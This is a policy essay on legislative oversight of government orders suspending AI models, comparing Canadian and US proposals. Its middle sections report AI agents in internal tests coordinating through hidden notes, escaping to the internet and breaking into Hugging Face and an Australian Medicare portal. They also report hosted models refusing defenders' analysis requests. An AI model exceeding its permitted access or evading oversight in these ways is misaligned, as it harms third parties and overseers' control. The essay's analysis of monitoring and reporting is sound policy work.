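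Every order, even one that lasted only a week, would lead to an inquiry. The FRONTIER Act's regular reports to Congress would come from the Secretary, whose own decisions are in question. The combined version gives the inquiry to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and would have 180 days to report after an order ends. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Comptroller General cannot make decisions that bind the executive, because Congress can remove the office-holder, but can investigate and make recommendations. The findings might also help a company that claimed compensation.

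### One case on three calendars

Suppose extremists use a hosted model to break into the control systems of several water treatment plants. Two plants shut down, and officials fear the next attack will poison people. On Monday 1 March the government orders the company to suspend the model. Assume that the attacks meet each law's test, that the company operates in the country concerned, and that legislators meet every weekday.

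| Step | *Emergencies Act* | FRONTIER Act | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order takes effect | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Legislators receive reasons | By 10 March | By 4 March, four committees only | By 4 March |
| Legislators vote | No deadline; debate begins by 11 March | No vote | By 25 March |
| Company can seek ordinary court review | From 1 March | After a final order, as late as 15 April | From 1 March |
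| Suspension ends if nobody takes another step | 31 March | 15 April | 31 March |
| First renewal due | 31 March | 14 July | 30 May, if Congress approved the order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the order could run for up to 45 days before ordinary court review opened and up to 135 days before its first renewal. A company that requested a hearing quickly could shorten both periods slightly. If it asked on 1 March, the Secretary would have to decide by 31 March, and the provisional order would lapse a week later. The wait would then be 37 days for court review and 127 days for the first renewal.

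Suppose the company installs a fix on Friday 12 March and thinks the danger is over. In Canada, twenty MPs could file a revocation motion that day. The Commons would have to take it up by 17 March and, if the government lacked a majority or its members rebelled, could vote to end the emergency that evening. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would ask the Secretary to lift the order and might wait until 26 March for an answer. If the Secretary refused, the company would have no ordinary access to a court until a final order came. In the combined version, the Secretary would have to answer by 17 March, and a judge could review a refusal at once. Members of Congress would vote by 25 March and would probably have test results for the repaired model by then.

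### What the US Constitution allows

Because of *Chadha*, Congress cannot copy the Canadian rule that either House may revoke an emergency. A resolution of approval avoids this problem because both chambers pass it and the president signs it, like any other law. The president would rarely have reason to refuse, since the order came from a member of the president's own cabinet.

Some lawyers think approval rules are still open to challenge. Their argument concerns the REINS Act, a bill that would prevent major federal regulations from taking effect until Congress approved them. Opponents say that one chamber could then block a regulation by refusing to vote for it, making the bill in effect a legislative veto. Supporters reply that a chamber does not change the law by declining to pass something. No court has settled the point, because Congress has never enacted the bill. The Congressional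 Research Service suggests that the answer may depend on whether Congress is voting on a legal rule or on a proposal.

To put a suspension order on the safer side of that line, the statute should let the Secretary suspend a model for no more than 30 days. Only Congress could then authorize a longer suspension, and a chamber that refused would not be taking away any power the Secretary already had. The tariffs that lapsed in July 2026 worked this way.

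Congress should also plan for losing in court. If judges struck down only the approval rule, as they have usually done with legislative vetoes, the Secretary might keep the power to suspend models without having to seek approval. A clause stating that the power ends if the approval rule is struck down would make this unlikely.

A vote about a single company could also violate the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom members of the House had accused of subversion. But Congress may sometimes single someone out. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law about one former president's papers after asking whether the burden resembled historical punishments,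 whether it served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had meant to punish.

The federal appeals court in Washington has since rejected attainder claims from Kaspersky, a Russian software company whose products Congress had banned from government computers, and from TikTok, which Congress had named in a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. A resolution approving a suspension has a good chance of surviving too, particularly if the company can end the suspension by repairing the flaw. The text should approve the order without criticizing the company. Members would also need to be careful about what they said, because a speech about teaching a company a lesson would be evidence of intent to punish.

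Congress could avoid naming anyone by approving a suspension of every model with a certain dangerous ability. That would also be fairer to the first company caught, whose rivals may have the same flaw. But it could suspend models that nobody had tested, and the vote would become a decision about a whole industry.

Justice Lewis Powell raised a related concern in *Chadha*, that Congress should not decide the "rights of specific persons" without the rules and procedures that bind a court. The majority did not adopt his reasoning, and Congress has long passed private laws that help named individuals. Still, his concern is a good reason to let the company answer the evidence before members vote and to let it challenge the order in court afterwards. The resolution should state that approval does not make an unlawful order lawful, because a judge might otherwise treat the vote as settling whether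 the order was lawful.

A Westminster parliament, such as Canada's or Britain's, has far more freedom. It can let one chamber or even a committee cancel an order, and neither country has a constitutional ban on bills of attainder, although Canadian courts can strike down a law that violates the Charter. But the government normally has a majority in the elected chamber, so the ministers who issued an order would usually control the vote on it. To counter this, a parliament could require more than a simple majority for renewals, as Bruce Ackerman proposed, or give the opposition control of the committee that examines the evidence. It would be harder to stop a prime minister from treating the vote as a matter of confidence, as many members believed Justin Trudeau had done in 2022.

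### Secret evidence

To convince legislators that a model is dangerous, the Secretary might have to describe a software flaw that thousands of organisations have not yet repaired, or the exact wording that gets past the model's safeguards. The company might have to explain how those safeguards work if it wants to convince legislators that the danger is exaggerated. Attackers could use either explanation, and competitors could use the company's.

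Canada uses a small committee whose members take an oath of secrecy. The combined version uses a joint committee of the House and Senate, with equal numbers from each party. The statute would create this committee in advance, because Canada's started work a month after the 2022 emergency had ended. The committee would receive the unredacted finding within three days of the order. It would hear from the government's testers, the company and outside specialists in closed sessions, and could ask for a disputed test to be rerun.

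Before the vote, the committee would publish answers to four fixed questions: whether the model can do what the Secretary says, whether other models can do it too, whether a narrower order would work, and what the company has to fix. It could answer them all without publishing the attack code. Members outside the committee would have to trust colleagues who had seen the code, so the report should show who disagreed and on which question.

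This works only if both parties get the same access. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to lead the House Intelligence Committee in January, recently complained that Republicans had shut the committee out of closed-door interviews with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). If a majority could do that during a suspension, the opposition would have to vote based only on what the Secretary chose to tell it. The committee would also need technical staff with security clearances before the first emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government still lacks workable arrangements for sharing classified material with people who evaluate models.

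An American committee would have less power than the Canadian one, which can cancel a secret order by its own vote. In 1986, Congress gave nine of its members a veto over the authority that ran Washington's two airports. The Supreme Court struck this down, even though the members supposedly sat as individuals. Congress then replaced the veto with a right to make recommendations, which delayed the authority's decisions while Congress considered them, but an appeals court rejected that too. A committee on AI could investigate, report and advise, but the order could not depend on its consent.

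### Judges, experts or legislators

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a court can act fast enough for this work. On 9 March 2026 the company sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and on 26 March it won a preliminary injunction, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Judge Rita Lin put the injunction on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The two periods total 24 days, less than the 30 that Congress would have in the combined version.

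Lin also found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. Legislators would have struggled to judge this fairly, because members of the president's party would have had little wish to look for retaliation, and their opponents might have seen it even if there was none.

Courts are less useful when officials issue an order in good faith and the dispute is over whether it is wise. No legal rule determines how large a chance of a poisoned water supply justifies taking a tool away from millions of people, and judges tend to defer to officials on such judgments. A court also has to wait for someone to sue. In June, Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the only lawsuit came from a customer. A confirmation vote takes place even if the company doesn't sue because it wants to stay on good terms with the government.

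An expert agency could test a disputed jailbreak within days and keep testing as the company made repairs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. But the Institute also points out that specialists have not agreed on how to measure some of the most serious risks, including loss of control over a model. It adds that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from those who know the technology best, usually the companies.

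Such an agency would also answer to the executive. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to consult an Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding, but the Secretary could go ahead without that official's agreement. An expert who thought the evidence was weak could object and be overruled in private.

The first argument for involving legislators is consent. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, complained that President Trump had taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress and "in near-total secrecy". A statute would supply the authority, and a vote on each long suspension would end much of the secrecy, because members would have to defend that order in public and voters could later vote them out for it. Legislators can also consider people who have no standing in a court case about the Secretary's powers,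 such as patients whose hospital relied on the model.

Few members of Congress can read attack code, and critics will object to the vote on that ground. Most judges can't either, and members would vote after specialists had tested the model and the committee had reported. This answer to the objection is weaker when the specialists disagree, because each party could then pick the one it preferred.

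A suspended company would lose revenue every day while its competitors gained customers, so both would lobby members of Congress intensely for three weeks. The executive faces the same pressure, as the reported call from Amazon's chief executive in June suggests, though it is harder to see. Congress could require members to publish their meetings with AI companies while a resolution was pending, which would not stop the lobbying but would let voters know about it.

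Party loyalty is the hardest objection to answer. If one party holds the White House and both chambers, its members may approve anything, as a majority usually does in Ottawa or London. From January 2027, the United States will have a Republican president and Democratic control of both chambers. A Secretary would then need votes from the other party, so the check would be real. But that party's leaders could also hold back the resolution until they got their way on an unrelated bill, and if the talks failed, the suspension would lapse and a dangerous model would go back online. Fear of being blamed for the next attack would probably restrain them, but a statute cannot guarantee that.

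These weaknesses are a reason to use legislators sparingly. In the combined version, specialists test the model in the first days, a judge can step in at any time, and Congress decides only whether a suspension should last longer than 30 days. June's order would have ended before either chamber had to vote. Anthropic would have gained more from the written finding, due on 15 June, and a clear right to challenge it in court than from a vote. The vote would matter if the government wanted to keep an order in force for months, after the first alarm had passed and the company had had time to attempt a repair.

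## Speed: whether the timetable fits AI development

The combined version would give Congress 24 days to vote on a suspension. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took less than 13 hours to get from one hijacked process at Hugging Face to administrator access across several groups of its servers, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A parliamentary timetable looks hopelessly slow by comparison. Some American lawmakers would rather slow the technology than speed up Congress. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Sanders' office, presents a halt on new data centres as a way to give democracy "a chance to catch up".

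The model would go offline before Congress voted, so the comparison with a 13-hour attack is misleading. In June, Anthropic took both of its models offline the evening the order arrived. Congress would decide only whether the model stays off after the 30th day, and by then accurate test results matter more than speed. If the Secretary was wrong, a slow vote would leave users without a harmless model for up to a month, though the company can go to court from the first day.

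Legislatures can also act quickly when members are frightened. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, and the US Congress authorised the use of military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That authorisation had no expiry date, and presidents relied on it for more than two decades.

Congress has been much slower to pass laws on AI. Members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went straight to two House committees. More than four months later, neither bill had become law.

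These delays suggest that Congress could not create the procedure during an emergency and would have to pass the statute beforehand. They don't prove that Congress would miss a 24-day deadline. A resolution on a suspension order involves one question and comes to a vote on a fixed day, whereas the FRONTIER Act involves dozens of disputed questions, including which state laws it should override.

### When the government does not know

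An official can suspend a model only after learning that something has gone wrong and whose model caused it. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long that can take. Both involved agents that OpenAI was running internally without the safeguards it puts on its public models.

The events that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face began in May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs started leaving notes for one another in a service meant for downloading software. Some found a way onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity during a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff shut down the download service after finding that agents had taken it over. Hacking tests resumed two days later. Agents then found another flaw, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

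Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model was behind it. It could have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model running on somebody's own computers. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the intrusion with their own tests until 20 July. Before then, a Secretary who wanted to act on the disclosure would not have known where to send an order.

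The other incident took far longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia and could not get the data it needed from one government body. In the early hours of 19 June it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach in a later review of billions of agent runs and had documented it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

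OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare read the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
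| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The victim knows of the break-in | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| The public learns that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July | 24 September |
| Days from break-in to that disclosure | 10 | 97 |

Even after the email, Australian ministers did not feel confident that they understood the agent's actions until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later, he dated it to 18 July, a month after the date in the tabled documents, and complained that the company had taken "way too long".

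The Medicare breach did little damage. The agent saw no personal information, and the deputy prime minister described the data as not particularly sensitive. But OpenAI's email came 83 days after the break-in, nearly as long as the 90 days that a first order and an approved extension last together in the combined version. If the agent had done something worse, a faster vote would have made no difference, because there would have been nothing to vote on until the email arrived.

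These may not be the only cases. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Members of Congress also struggled to get the facts about the Hugging Face incident. In August, Representative Greg Casar's office published a letter asking OpenAI for the incident logs and a basic timeline, including when the company first knew (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, and Casar called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). By then Congress did have a detailed account in OpenAI's published technical report, but the company had written it itself.

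The obvious remedy is a duty to report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists what companies would have to report under the FRONTIER Act: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that three of these would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt, and that a model that escapes its test environment would arguably count as a loss of control. It adds that under the bill the government could learn about a great deal but act only on very large dangers. For instance, the Secretary would probably have heard about the Medicare breach, but could not have suspended the model without finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

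A reporting deadline also starts only when the company notices the incident. If a 15-day limit like California's had applied to the Medicare breach, starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did but still more than two months after the breach.

Companies would have to watch their internal tests more closely to shorten that first delay. OpenAI concludes in its report that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The company had switched such protections off to measure the models' full capabilities. A monitor that alerts staff without blocking the model would not spoil that measurement, so a law could reasonably require one.

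### Harm that an order cannot reverse

After some events, no order can control a model or its effects, so it hardly matters whether the legislature votes within three days or thirty days.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, as the Hugging Face incident illustrates. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, apparently because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. Open weights helped the defenders here, and Hugging Face advised others to have such a model ready in advance, but an attacker could use the same kind of model in the same way.

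An order could still prevent publication if it came first. The FRONTIER Act covers deployment, which should include putting weights online. But the Secretary would need to know that the company was about to publish and have evidence that the model was dangerous, which is hard unless officials see the model beforehand. Newsday reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June setting up a framework for federal vetting of powerful models. If that process missed a dangerous ability, a confirmation vote a month after publication would decide only whether the developer could keep offering a model that others already had.

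A spy, a criminal or perhaps a model could also copy weights without the company's consent. In July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An intruder with that kind of access to the servers holding a model's weights might be able to copy them. A suspension would then take the model away from its lawful users, but a thief abroad would ignore the order from Washington and keep running the copy.

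Harm during internal use is different, because an order can stop the model but usually comes after the damage. According to OpenAI's (2026) update to its first disclosure, the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, so outsiders had no chance to notice that it was unusually persistent or had learned to work around restrictions, and only OpenAI saw the warnings of May and June.

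A government suspension order issued on 21 July, the day of the public announcement, would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI had stopped the hacking tests the day before, and the agents had long since downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The order could still have kept the model off until someone outside the company had examined it, a useful but much smaller benefit. An order on 27 June could have prevented the break-in, but at that point OpenAI's own staff did not think they needed to stop the test.

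### How long a model stays current

Even an order that arrives in time can end up applying to a model that no longer matters, because the leading companies now replace their best models every couple of months. Anthropic announced its first Mythos system in April (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, six to ten weeks later. OpenAI planned the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July. Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was still on hold on 26 August, but by 9 September the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) described it as the company's newest. That gap was about seven to nine weeks, and it might have been shorter if OpenAI had not delayed the release while it reviewed its safety practices.

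Two intervals are a small sample, but they are enough for a rough comparison. Suppose the Secretary had suspended GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

| Order | Ends on | Had OpenAI's next model probably arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Combined version, first order (30 days) | 8 August | No |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (45 days) | 23 August | No |
| Combined version, first order and approved extension (90 days) | 7 October | Yes |
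| FRONTIER Act, provisional and final orders (135 days) | 21 November | Yes |

Congress would first vote while people still wanted to use the suspended model, but by the renewal vote, 90 days in, its maker might have replaced it. Competitors also release new models during a suspension, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-5.6 to selected partners two weeks into the suspension of Anthropic's models.

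A successor model can defeat the purpose of a suspension order in two ways. If it has the same dangerous ability but isn't covered by the order, the suspension protects nobody. If it has the ability but much better safeguards, keeping the old model offline does little harm but wastes time. Legislators would need test results for both models to know which case applied.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) has a clause on modified and derived models that is meant to deal with dangerous successors to a suspended model. It covers versions that the company has retrained, compressed or merged with another model, and models "developed after service of the order" that the company trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings.

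The clause is weaker against a model the company built separately. Companies begin work on the next model well before they release the current one. On 19 July, ten days after the planned release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was already testing an internal model from the same family as Astra. If the Secretary had suspended GPT-5.6 on 9 July, OpenAI could have argued that it had developed Astra before the order, or that Astra did not depend substantially on GPT-5.6. Engineers would have to trace where the training data came from to settle this, and the company has most of the records.

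The Secretary could instead amend the order to name the new model. That seems better, because the Secretary would need evidence that the new model was itself dangerous, not just that it was derived from a suspended one. But in the combined version, an amendment should not extend the order's expiry date or avoid the vote. Otherwise, Congress might approve the suspension of one model and later find that its approval covered three.

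If the first order had already lapsed, the Secretary would need materially different facts to issue another. A new model's stronger hacking skills would probably count, but a new name alone would not.

OpenAI's response in July suggests that a company can trace related models, although not perfectly. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research prototype's wider family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version, which few people had been using, and shut that down too. OpenAI wanted to comply but still took six days after the first report to find this version, so inspectors should not take a single assurance from a less willing company as proof.

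Congress could avoid some of these problems by approving conditions that outlast a particular model. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Secretary define a restriction by whether a safeguard is present. An order might bar a company from offering a model, or any replacement for it, to the public until that version passed a stated test. Congress would not have to vote again to allow a safe successor or block a dangerous one.

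### An emergency with no obvious end

Canada's *Emergencies Act* requires a national emergency to be temporary, and its expiry dates make sense on that assumption. Floods recede, for example, and police cleared the streets of Ottawa in 2022. A U.S. Act on fuel for power stations, reproduced in part in the House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, similarly allows emergency orders when coal or other fuel runs short. Officials can tell fairly easily when a coal shortage is over, and an order may last only as long as the emergency or 90 days, whichever is less. The president must send any extension to Congress.

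Some dangers from AI are like that. If researchers find a way around a model's safeguards, the company can repair them and officials can test the repair. But the underlying skill remains, and each new model is likely to be better than the last at finding flaws in software. Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Similar incidents at three companies in one summer suggest that the problem is industry-wide and will last.

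A government could therefore have a good reason to renew a suspension at every expiry date, and legislators would have a political reason too. A Politico poll cited by Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, found that about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. A legislator whose voters see this risk may find it safer to approve another 60 days than to explain why a suspended model came back. France extended its state of emergency six times by parliamentary vote, and American presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades. Short AI suspensions could likewise turn into a permanent system of control without Congress ever having debated such a system.

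On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders applied the language of emergency to this kind of lasting problem, telling the Senate that AI was a national emergency that demanded "immediate and bold action from Congress". The statement had no legal effect, as Gioino explained, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since the Senate sent it to a committee in September. He planned to reintroduce it in January.

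Giella lists the dangers Sanders had in mind, including lost jobs, threats to privacy and democracy, harm to children's emotional well-being and the future of humanity. None of these will be over in 30 days. If a president took Sanders at his word and formally declared an emergency, it could easily join those that presidents renew every year. But Sanders was asking Congress to pass a law, which is the better course for dangers like these, because ordinary legislation can set rules for every company and pay for inspectors without anyone having to pretend the problem is temporary.

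Defenders of expiry dates answer the worry about endless renewal by arguing that a fixed end date makes legislators return to the subject. By the second or third renewal, they say, legislators will have good reason to write a permanent law instead. Canada's Parliament did something like this in December 1970, when it replaced the cabinet's emergency regulations with a narrower temporary statute. Repeated votes would also give members a record they now lack of tested cases showing which dangers recur and which repairs work.

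The reply is only partly convincing. An expiry date forces a decision about the suspended model, but members of Congress could keep renewing the suspension every 60 days because they cannot agree on a general law. Permanent legislation may also simply keep the emergency powers in a milder form, as France's security law of 2017 did. Pressure after an incident does not reliably produce a law either. The Hugging Face break-in had not led to one by December. The Medicare breach gave Australia's government another reason to propose a dedicated AI safety law, but the government does not plan to introduce one until 2027.

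A limit on renewals would make the expiry date more effective. The statute could allow Congress to extend a suspension twice by the fast procedure, with its short debates and guaranteed vote. Any further extension would require an ordinary bill, with committee hearings and open amendment. With a 30-day first order and 60-day extensions, Congress would need that bill after 150 days. A later Congress could remove the limit, but it would have to do so openly, and a majority that had been renewing out of habit would have to explain why it wanted to continue.

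## Private ownership and the option of voting on releases

Canada's *Emergencies Act* restrains the cabinet, which holds the exceptional power. In February 2022 the cabinet could make banks freeze accounts only because it had declared an emergency, and a vote against the declaration in either House would have removed that power. With AI, the power to change things suddenly usually belongs to a company. It decides when a model is ready and releases it without making a declaration, giving a legislature its reasons or accepting an expiry date.

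A vote on a suspension order therefore protects the company from the government. If Congress rejects the order or does not vote, the company can offer the model again. If Congress approves it, the model stays offline. Neither result affects models that officials never tried to suspend. In a year without suspension orders, Congress would not vote, whatever companies released.

This arrangement suits people who mainly fear that an official is acting on a grudge, a suspicion that June's order raised. It offers much less to people who mainly fear the companies, because it does not slow deployment.

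Whether legislators should also vote on releases depends partly on how closely a release resembles an emergency power. Companies can sell most new products without asking a legislature because, unlike governments, they cannot arrest anyone, and people can decline to use their products. But a model can harm people who never chose to use it. For example, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking tests, although a vote on releases would not have covered those internal tests.

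### Provisional releases and licences

Congress could treat the company much as the Canadian Act treats the cabinet. Under a *provisional release*, the company would release a model when it chose, send Congress its test results and reasons within three days, and withdraw the model after 30 days unless Congress had approved it. A stricter version would keep the model inside the company until it had a licence.

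| What legislators vote on | Who acts first | What happens without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian declaration of emergency | The cabinet | The emergency continues until its expiry date |
| Suspension order, combined version | The Secretary of Commerce | The order ends and the company can offer the model again |
| Provisional release | The company | The company must withdraw the model |
| Licence before release | Nobody | The model stays inside the company |

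A provisional release would give legislators evidence from real use that laboratory tests cannot fully provide. It would also let people use a harmless model straight away. But attackers could use a dangerous one for a month, and if the company had published the weights, withdrawing the model would achieve little. By the 30th day, millions of people might rely on the model for their work, so members would hesitate to vote against it. An opponent in the leadership of either chamber could take the model off the market just by delaying the vote.

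A licence could also expire. An agency might permit a release for one year and then review the model again, with a record of what had gone wrong. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted by Biometric Update, warned that testing before release "is not enough" and that the government also needs reports of harm afterwards. Expiry would force officials to read those reports. But companies now replace their leading models every couple of months, so a one-year licence would mostly affect older models still used in other companies' products.

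### Two bills on what happens before release

No bill before Congress would have legislators vote on each release. Two bills would give a federal agency a role in releases, but they differ greatly in the powers the agency would have.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requested, which could include the code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model or published its weights without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day.

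The model would not have to pass the tests. The Department would give the company a report on the risks, but a company that had cooperated fully could release the model even if the Department found that it would help someone build a weapon. The bill contains no approval requirement, although Biometric Update described it as putting "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) more accurately described the bill as giving the Department no direct power to regulate, and predicted that the duty to hand over information would grow into such a power.

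That prediction is plausible, because the Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would include options for licensing, and the programme would develop options for dealing with superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything), up to nationalising its development.

Any new definition of the covered models would need approval from Congress by joint resolution, and Congress would also decide after seven years whether to renew the programme. In both cases, inaction would favour the companies. Engineers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, so if Congress never voted on a new definition, some dangerous models could fall below the old threshold.

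The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would go much further. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced model and get the department's final approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

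| | Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | No approval | Company submits a plan to the new department |
| Before release | Company takes part in testing and hands over material | Company needs the department's approval |
| Can officials refuse a release? | Only if the company has not cooperated | Yes |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
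| If Congress does nothing more | Testing ends after seven years | The ban on superintelligence continues |

A company that ignored the 2025 bill for a year would owe at least $365 million in fines, about 7 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. A large developer might decide that a lead over its competitors was worth that much, unless a court set the fine well above the minimum. Few executives would risk 20 years in prison for the same lead.

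The 2026 bill's definitions are a harder problem. According to the summary from Sanders and Casar, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A broad reading could include models already on sale, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any system that counted as superintelligence. Many current models can also deceive people in tests. Congress would need much narrower wording unless it intends to withdraw products that people use every day.

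The bill has some support inside the industry. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it, but says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

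### Consent and its costs

The argument for letting the public decide on releases is that the whole public bears the risk. If a model might help someone cause a pandemic, people who never use it have as much at stake as the company's shareholders, but only the company decides whether to release it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, argues that a handful of technology executives should not settle humanity's future. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. Its June 2026 policy blueprint, reproduced by the Institute for Security and Technology, states that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

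Officials already influence releases without public consent. President Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary vetting process, and the government has kept its rules confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish them. The 28 groups that signed included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, which rarely agree about regulation. The signatories warned that the process could restrict public access to models, and that sharing its rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones.

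Publishing those rules or passing a statute would answer much of the complaint. Requiring legislators to consent to each model, rather than to a general rule, would take far more of their time. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a new leading model every two months, Congress would face 30 votes a year. Under the debate limits in the ARTICLE ONE Act, those votes could take up to 420 hours of the Senate's time, or more than fifty eight-hour days. Members would soon approve releases in batches without reading the evidence, as legislatures have done with long-running emergencies.

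Lobbying would also be worse for votes on releases than for votes on suspensions, which would hopefully be rare. Every developer would need a majority in both chambers several times a year to sell its main product, and its competitors would benefit from each delay. A large company could afford to lobby Congress permanently, but a new one might run out of money while it waited for a vote, even if its model was safer.

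Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, quotes Sanders's fear that Congress is "totally unprepared" for the changes under way. Sanders was arguing for a pause in construction, but his remark is also some evidence for the objection that legislators lack the expertise to judge 30 sets of test results a year.

The White House has objected most forcefully on the grounds of competition with other countries. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that America was ahead of China "by a lot". A vote in Congress would not delay a Chinese release. But a large lead would make a 30-day delay less damaging, and a company waiting for permission to release one model could still work on the next. A halt to development, such as the pause in the 2026 bill, would be a greater disadvantage. Casar acknowledged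 that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and the bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

### Voting on the standard

Congress can already give consent more easily by setting the safety standards and letting an agency check each model against them. If a model failed, Anthropic's framework would let the government block its release, but OpenAI's blueprint would not. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft of more than 250 pages that two House members released in June 2026, relied on outside audits, published safety reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to the accounting firm EY.

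An agency could handle the number of releases much better than Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with about five developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But where specialists haven't yet agreed on a test for a danger, Congress could only name the danger in law and leave the agency to work out what the standard meant.

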